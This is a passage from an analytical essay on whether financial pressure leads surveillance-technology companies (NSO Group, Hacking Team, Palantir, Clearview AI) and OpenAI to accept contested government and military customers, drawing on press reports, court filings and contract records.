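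Moody's had already lowered NSO's rating from B2 to B3. Later in November it cut the rating two more levels to Caa2, eight levels below investment grade, and warned that the risk of default was growing, as Globes reported in *Moody's* (2021). By December traders were quoting NSO's debt at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar.

### The proposal to sell to "elevated risk" customers

By then Novalpina's partners had fallen out, and the fund's investors had handed control to Berkeley Research Group (BRG), an American consultancy. NSO briefly had a new chief executive, Isaac Benbenisti, whose job was to move it towards selling only to democracies, as BRG wanted.

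At a meeting in New York, Hulio told BRG's managers that NSO could miss its November payroll and suggested selling to risky clients again, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that 9to5Mac quotes at length. Hulio saw one way to raise cash fast enough to pay salaries and service the debt, according to the newspaper's account as quoted in a blog post, *NSO Group* (2022). NSO would revive a defunct internal committee to approve sales to customers that the company's own checks had flagged as "elevated risk".

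BRG's lawyers refused. Hulio then suggested moving the code and engineers to a new company with a new name, which the American blacklist would not cover. He indicated that the new company's owner might be "a top US defense contractor".

The lenders also wanted NSO to keep selling. They included the bank Credit Suisse and two American hedge funds, Senator and Birch Grove. *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022) drew on hundreds of pages of documents from a court case in Tel Aviv. In a December 2021 letter, the lenders' lawyers accepted "the need for caution" but complained that BRG had stopped NSO from taking any new customers and had deepened NSO's cash crisis. BRG's lawyers replied that the only new customers on offer were "elevated risk", and that the lenders wanted BRG to "blindly sanction" those sales.

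Bloomberg's source said NSO had cut off at least seven customers since 2019, worth a combined $80 million to $100 million a year. That averages $11 million to $14 million each. One new contract of that size would have covered about a fifth of the yearly interest, or been equal to most of the cash that NSO's Pegasus unit had left in September.

At NSO, the lenders favoured the riskier sales, and the majority owner's representative, BRG, blocked them. Under the theory of risk shifting, the owners would be the ones to gamble, with the lenders' money. BRG later said in filings at London's High Court that NSO's shares were "valueless", according to The Wire. Owners of worthless shares usually have a strong reason to gamble. But BRG was a caretaker hired to wind up the fund, whose investors included public pension funds, and it would probably have taken much of the blame for a new scandal. The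 lenders had first claim on any new revenue. Hulio fits the theory better, because he was a founder whose shares would be worth something only if NSO recovered.

NSO's lenders wanted cash, and the safeguards were delaying it. This also resembles the finding that workplace injuries rose after lenders gained more say over struggling companies.

### What happened to NSO

At the end of October 2021, BRG agreed to lend $10 million. Its lawyer told the court that the money was meant for NSO's drone company. 9to5Mac reports that a loan, possibly this one, got NSO through its payroll crisis.

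The new sales apparently did not come that year. According to BRG's court filings, NSO disclosed on 1 December that it had received no new customer bookings for Pegasus since July. The filings also describe an agreement by the lenders to hold off on enforcing the debt. NSO called the claims about its bookings and finances "baseless" and said demand for its products was strong.

In January 2022 Integrity Partners, an American investment firm, offered to invest $300 million in NSO and limit its sales to the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the deal failed. In March 2023 the lenders transferred ownership to Lavie, and in 2025 investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for tens of millions of dollars, according to CTech. The company had lost more than 90% of its value in six years.

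Some of the consequences took years to arrive. WhatsApp's owner sued NSO in 2019 for hacking WhatsApp users. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages, but in October 2025 a judge cut the award to $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO told the court that the order could threaten its existence (Starks, 2025, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*). A manager worried about next month's salaries has little reason to consider a court order that may come six years later.

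### How strong the NSO evidence is

This may be the most direct evidence on record of a technology company's chief executive proposing riskier customers to pay its bills. The *Financial Times* attributed the motive to Hulio himself, whereas in most cases it has to be guessed from the timing. Court documents confirm that owners and lenders were fighting over the same kind of sale within weeks.

Some of the evidence is one-sided. The story of the New York meeting favors BRG, which was in dispute with both Hulio and the lenders. In the passages Cheslow quotes, the lenders ask for new customers in general, and the phrase "elevated risk" comes from BRG's lawyers. The lenders were in effect asking for riskier sales only if BRG was right that only riskier customers were buying. A source on BRG's legal team said BRG would not have blocked sales to democracies. The press accounts also all concern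 the same dispute, so they do not independently confirm one another.

"Elevated risk" is also a vetting category, and a revived committee could have turned some of these customers down. 9to5Mac's description of the plan as tearing up NSO's rules therefore goes further than the evidence. But a committee that managers revive because they need money for salaries would be under great pressure to approve customers.

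The record supports the claim that a shortage of cash led to the proposal, but it does not prove that NSO went on to sell to a customer it would otherwise have refused. BRG might have missed such a sale. It complained to European lawmakers that NSO's managers had "ignored and/or frustrated" its questions about whether the company was operating lawfully, according to Slashdot's *NSO Group Keeping Owners 'in the Dark', Manager Says*.

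### Hacking Team's emails

Hacking Team was much smaller, with about 45 employees when a hacker published 400 gigabytes of its files in July 2015. VICE found that its customers included 23 intelligence agencies and 30 law enforcement agencies, and that an internal spreadsheet listed €40.1 million in total revenue from government clients. According to the data company Preqin, Hacking Team's revenue fell from $8.9 million in 2013 to $7.4 million in 2014 and $5.4 million in 2015.

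Hacking Team's early backers were two venture capital funds that apparently invested €1.5 million in 2007, according to Privacy International's *Did Hacking Team receive Italian public funding?*. The regional government of Lombardy indirectly owned the firm that managed one of the funds, and that firm's head of venture capital sat on Hacking Team's board.

The Intercept (2015) gives the main account of the emails. In autumn 2014 Italy froze all of Hacking Team's exports over human rights concerns. The company's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, warned a colleague that it had about €2 million and would "burn" about €500,000 a month, which left about four months of runway. He was probably counting total spending, but with exports frozen that would have been close to cash burn in the usual sense.

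Hacking Team asked its Italian government customers, military contacts and investors to lobby for it, and Italy lifted the freeze in November. Lombardy's regional government was among those that pressed the ministry. In this case, a public investor helped restore the company's freedom to sell, when it might have been expected to make the company more careful about its customers.

Sudan's intelligence service paid Hacking Team €960,000 in 2012, about 2.4% of the total in the spreadsheet. In June 2014 a United Nations panel monitoring sanctions on Sudan began asking about the sale. The company ignored the panel for months, then argued that its software was not a weapon. A lawyer advising the company wrote that it "should be treated like a sandwich vendor".

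Hacking Team cut off Sudan's service on 24 November 2014. That month its chief operating officer, Giancarlo Russo, wrote that the company was discussing export limits with the Italian ministry and that Sudan was the most sensitive case. Hacking Team badly needed cash at the time, but it gave up Sudan as a customer, apparently because the Italian government had threatened its other exports, which were worth much more.

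### Ethiopia and the "relevant sum"

Hacking Team discussed revenue more openly when it came to Ethiopia. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, reported that Ethiopia's government had tried to use the company's software against journalists abroad. In March 2015 it published evidence of another attempt. Hacking Team suspended the account and asked the Ethiopian agency to explain. The agency replied that its target was a leader of a terrorist organisation. Russo wrote that the Ethiopians seemed to be complying with their own law.

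The operations chief, Daniele Milan, favoured closing the account because the agency's clumsy hacking had exposed the software. "But I know that 700k is a relevant sum," he added in another email. The executives reinstated the licence and proposed a new contract with more training and supervision, which a colleague thought could add hundreds of thousands of euros to the bill.

If Milan meant euros, the sum would have covered six weeks of spending at Vincenzetti's rate. It was also about a tenth of the company's 2014 revenue. Human Rights Watch (2015) reviewed the same emails and described the contract under negotiation as worth at least $700,000. It found one employee who objected that keeping Ethiopia as a customer would show the company did not take its own policies seriously. But most of the argument was about whether the Ethiopians might expose the software to detection.

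Hacking Team (2015) replied in August 2015 that it had investigated, suspended its relationship with Ethiopia in the autumn of 2014 and ended it earlier in 2015. It said that nobody had shown that any surveillance took place, that Ethiopia was never under embargo, and that the leak did not include phone calls and meetings. In a second letter, Hacking Team (2015) argued that the emails show a broad discussion of how to respond.

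The reply is partly right. Ethiopia's licence had expired by the time of the leak in July, and the two sides had not signed a new contract. But the company had issued a temporary licence and begun negotiating that contract in April, which makes it doubtful that it had cut off the customer on principle. Milan's email is good evidence that the executives weighed the money, but weaker evidence that money decided the matter, because Milan was arguing for giving up the money and others thought the surveillance was legal.

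The leak nearly put Hacking Team out of business. The company lost about $1 million in 2015, and several key employees left. VICE's *Hacking Team Is Still Alive Thanks to a Mysterious Investor* reported that a Cyprus company called Tablem Limited took a 20% stake in 2016. The investor behind Tablem appeared to be Saudi, and Saudi agencies had bought Hacking Team's spyware since 2010. A former employee said the money came from the Saudi government, while Vincenzetti claimed not to know what role the investor had in that government. If the employee was right, a shortage of cash led Hacking Team to accept a controversial customer as a part-owner. In 2019 a Swiss-Italian company took control and merged Hacking Team into a new firm, Memento Labs, according to VICE's *Hacking Team's New Owner*.

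### Sales to repressive states in good years

Both firms had sold to repressive governments long before they ran short of money. NSO had about 100 customers at its peak in 2019, the year of its highest known revenue. The Pegasus Project listed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the buyers. Israel had sought closer ties with both countries, according to Michigan Public.

Diplomacy explains at least one of those sales better than debt does. NSO's Saudi permit had stalled after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then phoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to settle the matter in return for opening Saudi airspace to Israeli flights. This account comes from a *New York Times* investigation summarised in The Jewish Independent's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license* (2022).

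Hacking Team was selling to Morocco by 2010 and looking for business in Syria in 2011. In 2012, a competitor was criticised because its software had been used against activists in Bahrain. A Hacking Team account manager sent colleagues the news with a smiley face and mentioned "an opportunity". Bahrain's defence ministry bought Hacking Team's software in 2013, when the company's revenue was higher than in either of the next two years. Citizen Lab concluded from the company's emails that it aggressively courted authoritarian governments.

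Hacking Team did not depend on its worst customers. Its biggest customer was Mexico, which paid more than $6.3 million, followed by Italy, according to VICE News. Sudan came twelfth and Ethiopia fifteenth in The Intercept's 2015 ranking of 35 countries by sales. The company's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, may also have believed that such sales were justified. He called Morocco's king "a benevolent monarch" and challenged colleagues to name one democracy with a clean human rights record.

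A shortage of cash therefore cannot explain why these firms took on contested customers. It might explain why they found it hard to give those customers up, and NSO's record is more informative about this than Hacking Team's. If Bloomberg's source is right, between 2019 and 2021 NSO cut off customers worth roughly a third of its yearly revenue, even though its owners were already deep in debt. Hulio did not propose going back to risky customers until NSO was about to miss payroll. Service at airlines similarly suffered most when payments were pressing.

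NSO itself claims even greater restraint. Hulio said in January 2022 that it had sold to 40 countries, refused 90 and disconnected customers seven times, according to The Times of Israel's *CEO* (2022). 9to5Mac reported that a later chief executive, Yaron Shohat, said NSO had terminated ten customers but did not name them. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether NSO gave up good business or dropped customers it was about to lose anyway. The claim about lost revenue comes from one unnamed person, at a time when NSO was trying to interest American buyers.

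### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Spyware firms have very few possible buyers. NSO and Hacking Team sold only to governments, so a single customer could cover a noticeable share of either firm's costs. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and even a $200 million defence contract would cover only days of its cash burn. An AI lab's managers would rarely have Hulio's reason for wanting a particular government's money, though those at a much smaller AI company might.

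NSO's lenders could also demand interest on a fixed date, whereas the labs' shareholders generally cannot demand their money back. A lab that runs short can sell more shares, perhaps at a lower price, but NSO's shares were close to worthless. NSO's operations brought in $9.7 million more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2021. Its trouble came from the buyout debt and its new investments, while the labs' losses come mainly from building and running their products. The labs' long computing contracts are their closest equivalent to NSO's loans.

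The biggest difference between NSO and an AI lab is that NSO's product, Pegasus, has only one purpose, secret surveillance. NSO could not drop its surveillance customers and sell Pegasus for another use. According to BRG, the risky governments were the only new buyers left after the Pegasus Project. A lab can turn down a surveillance contract and still sell a coding assistant, so refusing costs it much less.

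## Surveillance software before profit: Palantir and Clearview AI

Palantir, an American data analysis company, could have dropped its most contested customers and stayed in business. Its software lets analysts search an organisation's separate databases together, and its customers include banks, hospitals and energy companies as well as intelligence agencies and armed forces. Palantir lost money for its first two decades and became profitable in 2023, so comparing its choices before and after that change can test whether losses made it accept contested work. Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces, has had fewer alternatives. It has been short of money for much of its history, and court records describe its finances in unusual detail.

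### Palantir's first backers

Peter Thiel, a founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, now its chief executive, and others. They wanted to use PayPal's fraud-detection methods to find terrorists. Leading venture capital firms, including Sequoia Capital, declined to invest in 2004, according to Fast Company's *From CIA cash to local police*. A partner at one venture firm suggested trying In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that the CIA set up in 1999 to back useful startups.

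In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, put $2 million into Palantir, according to Built In's *Inside Palantir*. IEEE Spectrum reported that Thiel invested about $30 million over the years. Fortune reported in 2013 that Palantir had raised more than $300 million, so In-Q-Tel had supplied less than 1% of the company's funding.

Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* argues that Palantir would not have survived without the CIA's investment and technical support. Thiel could have replaced the money, so the investment alone doesn't justify that claim. But the CIA was also an early customer, and a startup can hardly learn what software spies need without an intelligence agency as a customer. Rejection by ordinary investors may have pushed Palantir closer to the CIA, though its founders were already building software for counter-terrorism.

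### What Palantir earned, lost and refused

Palantir made its accounts public in August 2020, when it applied to list on the New York Stock Exchange. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020). The last row excludes pay in shares, so it is a rough guide to cash burn.

| | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 595 | 743 | 481 |
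| Net loss | 580 | 580 | 165 |
| Result without pay in shares | –332 | –338 | +17 |

At the end of June 2020, Palantir had $1.5 billion in cash, enough for more than four years at its 2019 burn rate. It also chose a direct listing, in which existing owners sell their shares and the company raises no money. A company running out of cash would probably have sold new shares.

Palantir depended on governments as a group. They supplied 47% of its revenue in 2019 and 54% in the first half of 2020, according to Government Technology's *Palantir Reveals Business Details Before Going Public*. Palantir estimated its potential market at $63 billion among governments and $56 billion among companies.

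For a time, Palantir had played down its government work and promoted its corporate deals because its link with law enforcement attracted criticism, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020). Before the listing, Karp took the opposite approach and told investors who wanted Palantir to have different clients to "pick a different company" (Chapman, 2020).

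Palantir also ruled out the Chinese Communist Party as a customer. Tech Monitor quotes its statement that working with the party is "inconsistent with our culture and mission", and that it does not consider sales opportunities with it. Palantir's market estimate excluded countries where it had chosen not to sell. Karp also wrote to investors that the company had repeatedly turned down chances to collect or sell data.

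Palantir was losing money when it made these refusals, so losses do not make a company take every customer. But refusing China probably cost Palantir little. US intelligence agencies would be reluctant to trust their secrets to a supplier that also worked for Beijing, so selling there could have cost the company more than it earned. Palantir also told investors that its customers valued its clarity about whose side it was on. Given these commercial reasons, the refusal is weak evidence that Palantir acted on principle.

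### The immigration contract that staff opposed

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, paid Palantir about $51.8 million between 2014 and 2019 for a case management system, according to Washington Technology's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019). Dwoskin and MacMillan reported in *The war inside Palantir* (2019) that more than 200 Palantir employees signed a letter to Karp about this work during the first Trump administration's crackdown on illegal immigration.

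Palantir still renewed the contract in August 2019. The Daily Beast reported that the deal could bring in $49 million over three years, a figure revealed by a mistake in ICE's redaction of the public documents. An alliance of more than 20 activist groups called the renewal a "shameless escalation" and planned a protest at Palantir's headquarters, according to The Mercury News' *ICE Renews Controversial Palantir Software Contract* (2019). The alliance also objected to a separate contract for Falcon, a mobile app that agents used during immigration raids.

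The renewal was worth about $16 million a year, or 2.2% of Palantir's 2019 revenue. Even if serving ICE had cost nothing, the money would have covered only about 5% of that year's loss, excluding stock-based pay, so Palantir could easily have survived without ICE. The Daily Beast wrote that Palantir "lives and dies by its work with the government", which is fair for government work as a whole, since it brought in nearly half of revenue.

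Losing the trust of other agencies would have cost Palantir much more than losing the $16 million a year from ICE. An army that plans its operations with Palantir's software needs to know that a staff petition won't cut off its supplier. Karp made this a selling point in his letter to investors, writing that Palantir stands by its partners "when it is convenient, and when it is not". A profitable company would have had the same commercial reason to keep ICE, because a reputation for dropping government customers would hurt it too.

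### Immigration and military work after 2023

Palantir made a net profit of $210 million in 2023 and $462 million in 2024. If it had kept ICE as a customer because it was losing money, it could now afford to drop the agency.

Palantir took on more immigration work instead. In April 2025 ICE awarded it $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The system is meant to help ICE choose whom to arrest and track in "near real-time" who leaves the country voluntarily. ICE renewed the contract that September, bringing the total to about $60 million. Fortune (2025) reported another contract with an immigration agency in December, along with objections from current and former employees.

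| | 2019 renewal | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the previous year | $595 million | $2.87 billion |
| Net result in the previous year | $580 million loss | $462 million profit |
| Value of the ICE contract | Up to $49 million | About $60 million |
| Contract as a share of that revenue | 8.2% | 2.1% |

Relative to Palantir's size, the 2025 contract was worth about a quarter as much as the 2019 one. It was also arguably more contested, because the new system helps select people for arrest.

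Military work grew far more. In the summer of 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over a period of up to ten years. The agreement absorbed dozens of existing contracts, so much of the $10 billion may not be new business. Some other AI companies, including Anthropic, now also supply their models to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir.

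Profit apparently did not make Palantir more selective, but the comparison is imperfect because much else changed between 2019 and 2025. The second Trump administration wanted far more deportations, and technology investors had become friendlier to security work. A profitable Palantir might have behaved differently under the conditions of 2019.

A company that depended on risky customers early on can also keep serving them after it no longer needs their money. After two decades of selling to security agencies, Palantir had probably lost many of the employees who objected to that work and attracted investors who approved of it. ICE had also come to depend on Palantir. It awarded the 2025 contract without competition, stating that no other company could deliver the system without unacceptable delays. A supplier in that position could insist on limits to how ICE uses its software, but there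 is no public sign that Palantir, now financially stronger, did so.

### Karp's explanation

Karp says these choices come from conviction. "We have certain beliefs and we will stick with those," he told investors in 2020, according to Chapman. In his letter, he argued that a society that sends soldiers into danger owes them good software, and that Silicon Valley's engineers "do not know more about how society should be organized" than anyone else.

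Karp's argument on deportations was closer to deference. AFP quotes him as writing that immigration policy "is not a software challenge; it's a political one". Supporters of any-lawful-use clauses reason in the same way. But Karp defers only to the United States and its allies, and deciding which governments deserve deference is itself a political judgment. His position therefore amounts to saying that Palantir should choose a side once and then not judge each use.

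Some evidence supports this explanation. The founders set out to work on counter-terrorism before they had any revenue to protect, and Karp kept the ICE contract despite a revolt among his staff. He was also unusually free to act on his beliefs. The founders' special shares were to give them up to 49.999999% of the votes after the listing, so outside investors could not easily have overruled them.

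The record contains no case in which Karp's beliefs cost Palantir a lot of money. Standing by ICE and refusing to work with China both pleased other government customers. Karp's convictions and Palantir's long-term commercial interest favored the same choices throughout, and either explains those choices better than a shortage of cash does.

### Clearview's early customers

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. The company copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and measured the faces in them. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the source pages. The database held three billion images by early 2020 and about ten billion by October 2021.

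Thiel was also an early backer of Clearview, with $200,000, as *The New York Times* reported in January 2020 in the article that made the company famous. Clearview already faced lawsuits when it raised $30 million in July 2021 at a $130 million valuation.

Clearview at first offered its product to almost anyone. The appeals court judge Hamilton (2026) writes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that its customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. The department store chain Macy's was one of them. People suing Clearview alleged that it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. A leaked client list that BuzzFeed News obtained in February 2020 covered more than 2,200 police forces, companies and other institutions in 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these institutions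 had only used free trials.

A need for cash does not explain well why Clearview gave away free trials and did favours for politicians, since neither brought in money. Clearview was behaving like a startup that had built a product before deciding who it was for, and a long list of users can impress investors even if few of them pay. The founders took the most disputed step, collecting billions of faces without consent, before any particular customer was involved.

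### How the law closed the private market

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on biometric data. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect measurements of someone's face. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, sued Clearview under this law in May 2020 and asked the court to order the company to change its behaviour.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database, paid or free, unless it complied with the Illinois law. It could no longer give accounts to government employees acting on their own initiative. For five years it could not serve state or local agencies in Illinois, and it had to let the state's residents block searches for their faces. In practice, this left Clearview with only federal and state agencies and their contractors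 as customers.

Clearview was short of money at the time. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025) that the company depended on investors and on government contracts that had "dried up during the litigation". Yet it gave up an entire class of paying customers. Hacking Team had also dropped Sudan as a customer, apparently under government pressure.

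A shortage of money may even have made Clearview more willing to settle. Continuing the case would have meant more legal bills, while accepting the ban didn't require a large payment. The court records don't establish whether Clearview's managers reasoned this way.

The law also explains Clearview's later dependence on police and immigration agencies better than its finances do. It had wanted to sell to shops too, but the settlement stopped it. According to Hamilton, Clearview has since extended its opt-out scheme to some other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it.

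### A company too poor to pay damages

People whose faces were in the database had brought their own lawsuits, and the courts combined eleven of them into one case. Illinois law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. If Clearview had collected the faces of only one million Illinois residents, damages at the lower rate would total $1 billion.

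Clearview's first settlement talks failed in 2022 because the company, which Hamilton called an "undercapitalized start-up", could not make a large immediate payment. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, reported that Clearview might run out of money before a trial ended. The plaintiffs' lawyers described the two sides as "trapped together on a sinking ship", Biometric Update reported. A bankruptcy would have left little for the people suing, because some of Clearview's lenders had first claim on its technology.

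Both sides had reasons to stress how poor Clearview was. The company wanted to pay less, and the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the judge to approve their deal. Andersen's account is more reliable because he had no stake in the outcome and Clearview had shown him details of its revenue and capital.

*An AI startup that doesn't have enough cash to settle* (Foody, 2024) reported that the deal gave the plaintiffs a share of Clearview's value instead of cash. If Clearview went public or was sold, they would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, which was worth $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from March 2025 until as late as September 2027. Clearview would have to take in about $304 million in those two and a half years for that payment to match the value of the stake.

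The people Clearview had harmed had to accept a smaller stake so that the company could keep raising money. Andersen explained that too large a share would have put off future investors, whom Clearview needed to survive.

The settlement also put no new limits on Clearview's business. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected to the deal, and some of the people it was meant to compensate said they would rather see Clearview go bankrupt than own part of it. Compensation would grow if Clearview sold more face searches, and the campaign group Public Citizen argued that the deal made people endorse the activity they were suing over.

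An appeals court cancelled the approval in July 2026 for a different reason. The settlement gave residents of Illinois ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) explain in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* that nobody had represented only the people who got one share. The judges did not object to paying in shares in itself, so a similar deal could return.

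Clearview's lack of money also made the law a weaker deterrent. A company worth $225 million can't lose more than that, even if it owes $1 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. In the decision rule above, the cost of a scandal is capped at what the company has to lose, so a poor company can rationally take risks that a rich one would avoid, shifting them onto the public. Damages could not make Clearview change its product, but the ACLU's settlement did change its customers, because a company can obey a court order even if it has no money.

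### Clearview's latest contracts

Clearview's recent federal contracts are small. ICE awarded it one worth $9.2 million in September 2025. *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons* (Will, 2026) reports that a year later the US Interior Department announced plans to buy six Clearview accounts for a unit that investigates missing and murdered Indigenous people. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the department's Bureau of Indian Affairs had already been using Clearview for months.

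Critics of Clearview usually object to its database and to what else police can do with it, though few people would object to using it to find missing women. In 2022, Democrats in Congress urged federal agencies to stop using Clearview, calling it "particularly dangerous". Its defenders point out that it has helped to solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused.

Ton-That predicted in 2024 that Clearview could have $1 billion to $2 billion in annual recurring revenue within five or ten years. Contracts of this size fall far short of that, though the company does not publish its accounts. Clearview is also contesting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator, and argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

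ICE gave new money to both Palantir and Clearview in September 2025, and both took the work. Palantir had just had its second profitable year, while Clearview had recently told a court that it couldn't afford to compensate the people in its database. Palantir's acceptance suggests that a shortage of cash does not decide whether a company takes such work.

However, neither company had to break its own rules to accept these customers. Palantir had worked for ICE since 2014, and ICE's parent department was using Clearview by 2021. An AI lab whose usage policy forbids surveillance would first have to change or waive that policy. A shortage of cash may matter more to a company deciding whether to abandon such a commitment than it did to Palantir or Clearview, which had not made one.

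## OpenAI and the US military

Unlike Palantir and Clearview, OpenAI had made such a commitment. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024. By the end of February 2026, it had agreed to let the Pentagon use them on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI changed its position in steps, and its funding at each step helps to test whether it dropped the rule because it was short of cash.

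### The end of the ban

The old policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI dropped the second example without announcing it, in a rewrite meant to make the page "clearer". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, for example by trying to "develop or use weapons". An army could now use ChatGPT for work that didn't involve weapons, injury or destruction, such as writing software or processing orders for supplies.

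OpenAI explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Verdict quotes a spokesperson saying it "was not clear" whether the old rule allowed such work. An exception for cyber defence would have resolved any uncertainty, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. It also told The Intercept that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission".

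Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new wording emphasised legality over safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought it would allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as the company avoided weapons, narrowly defined.

The ban had never completely kept the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models. Microsoft was licensed to sell them through its own cloud service, where OpenAI's policy did not apply, and OpenAI employees have said the Pentagon used them that way in 2023, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. The biggest practical effect of the rewording was to let OpenAI pursue military contracts itself.

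Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by then. The rewording brought in no immediate military revenue, and OpenAI announced its first partnership with a weapons maker almost eleven months later. OpenAI would probably have moved faster if it had urgently needed the Pentagon's money.

### Drone defence and the 2025 award

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril to defend against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). According to the press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the purpose was to protect American and allied personnel from attack.

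This work was close to the limit of the new policy. A model that helps soldiers identify and respond to a drone is part of the system that brings it down, even if the model doesn't fire the weapon. Suchman had already called it "disingenuous" to contribute to such systems while claiming no part in weapons. But far fewer people object to shooting down an attacking drone than to choosing targets for a missile. OpenAI was not short of money at the time, having raised $6.6 billion that October at a valuation of $157 billion.

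OpenAI won its first large award from the Pentagon in June 2025. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) valued it at $200 million and described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) emphasised the enterprise work, mentioning health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, and required every use to follow its usage policies. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the work would include AI agents for routine office tasks. In July the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI as well, with a ceiling of $200 million for each lab.

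The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 of OpenAI's $200 million agreement. By the end of March 2026, more than nine months after the award, it had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the commitment by one dollar, according to HigherGov's contract-tracking page, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. That left the recorded commitment at 1% of the $200 million.

In October 2025 OpenAI won a larger but less famous contract from US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which agreed to pay $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government. The two commitments total $5.5 million, about what OpenAI's customers paid it every four hours in 2025. The real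 total may be higher, because these records can omit classified orders and sales through resellers such as Microsoft.

When OpenAI won the June award, its run-rate revenue had reached $10 billion and it was raising up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million over two years, the $100 million a year would have equaled 1% of that run-rate revenue.

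The type of contract helps explain why a lab would want it anyway. Both awards were "other transaction agreements", which the Pentagon can use to develop prototypes without the standard federal contract terms, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the US government's auditors. A successful prototype can lead to a much larger order without a new competition. For example, the notice that announced OpenAI's award also lists a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships. The Navy gave it to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton without competition, using an exception for prototypes that go into production.

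### The classified-network agreement

OpenAI's military work grew quickly in early 2026. On 9 February it announced that it would put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes this as "joining the other frontier AI labs", so rivals were already on the platform. OpenAI was also part of a team competing for a $100 million prize to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said its role followed its usage policy.

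At the end of February the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday the 27th President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Altman told OpenAI's staff shortly afterwards that a deal was taking shape. Altman announced it publicly a few hours later.

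The agreement covers the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI's own usage policies set the limits. The new agreement has an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the Pentagon use the models for anything lawful, subject to some further conditions. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company accepted this language but had the Pentagon write the relevant laws into the contract.

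The same Friday, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion. The round was its largest up to then, so it was under unusually little financial pressure to accept any particular customer.

### The three red lines

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three limits. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as a social credit system. OpenAI says it enforces these limits through the contract, technical controls and its own staff.

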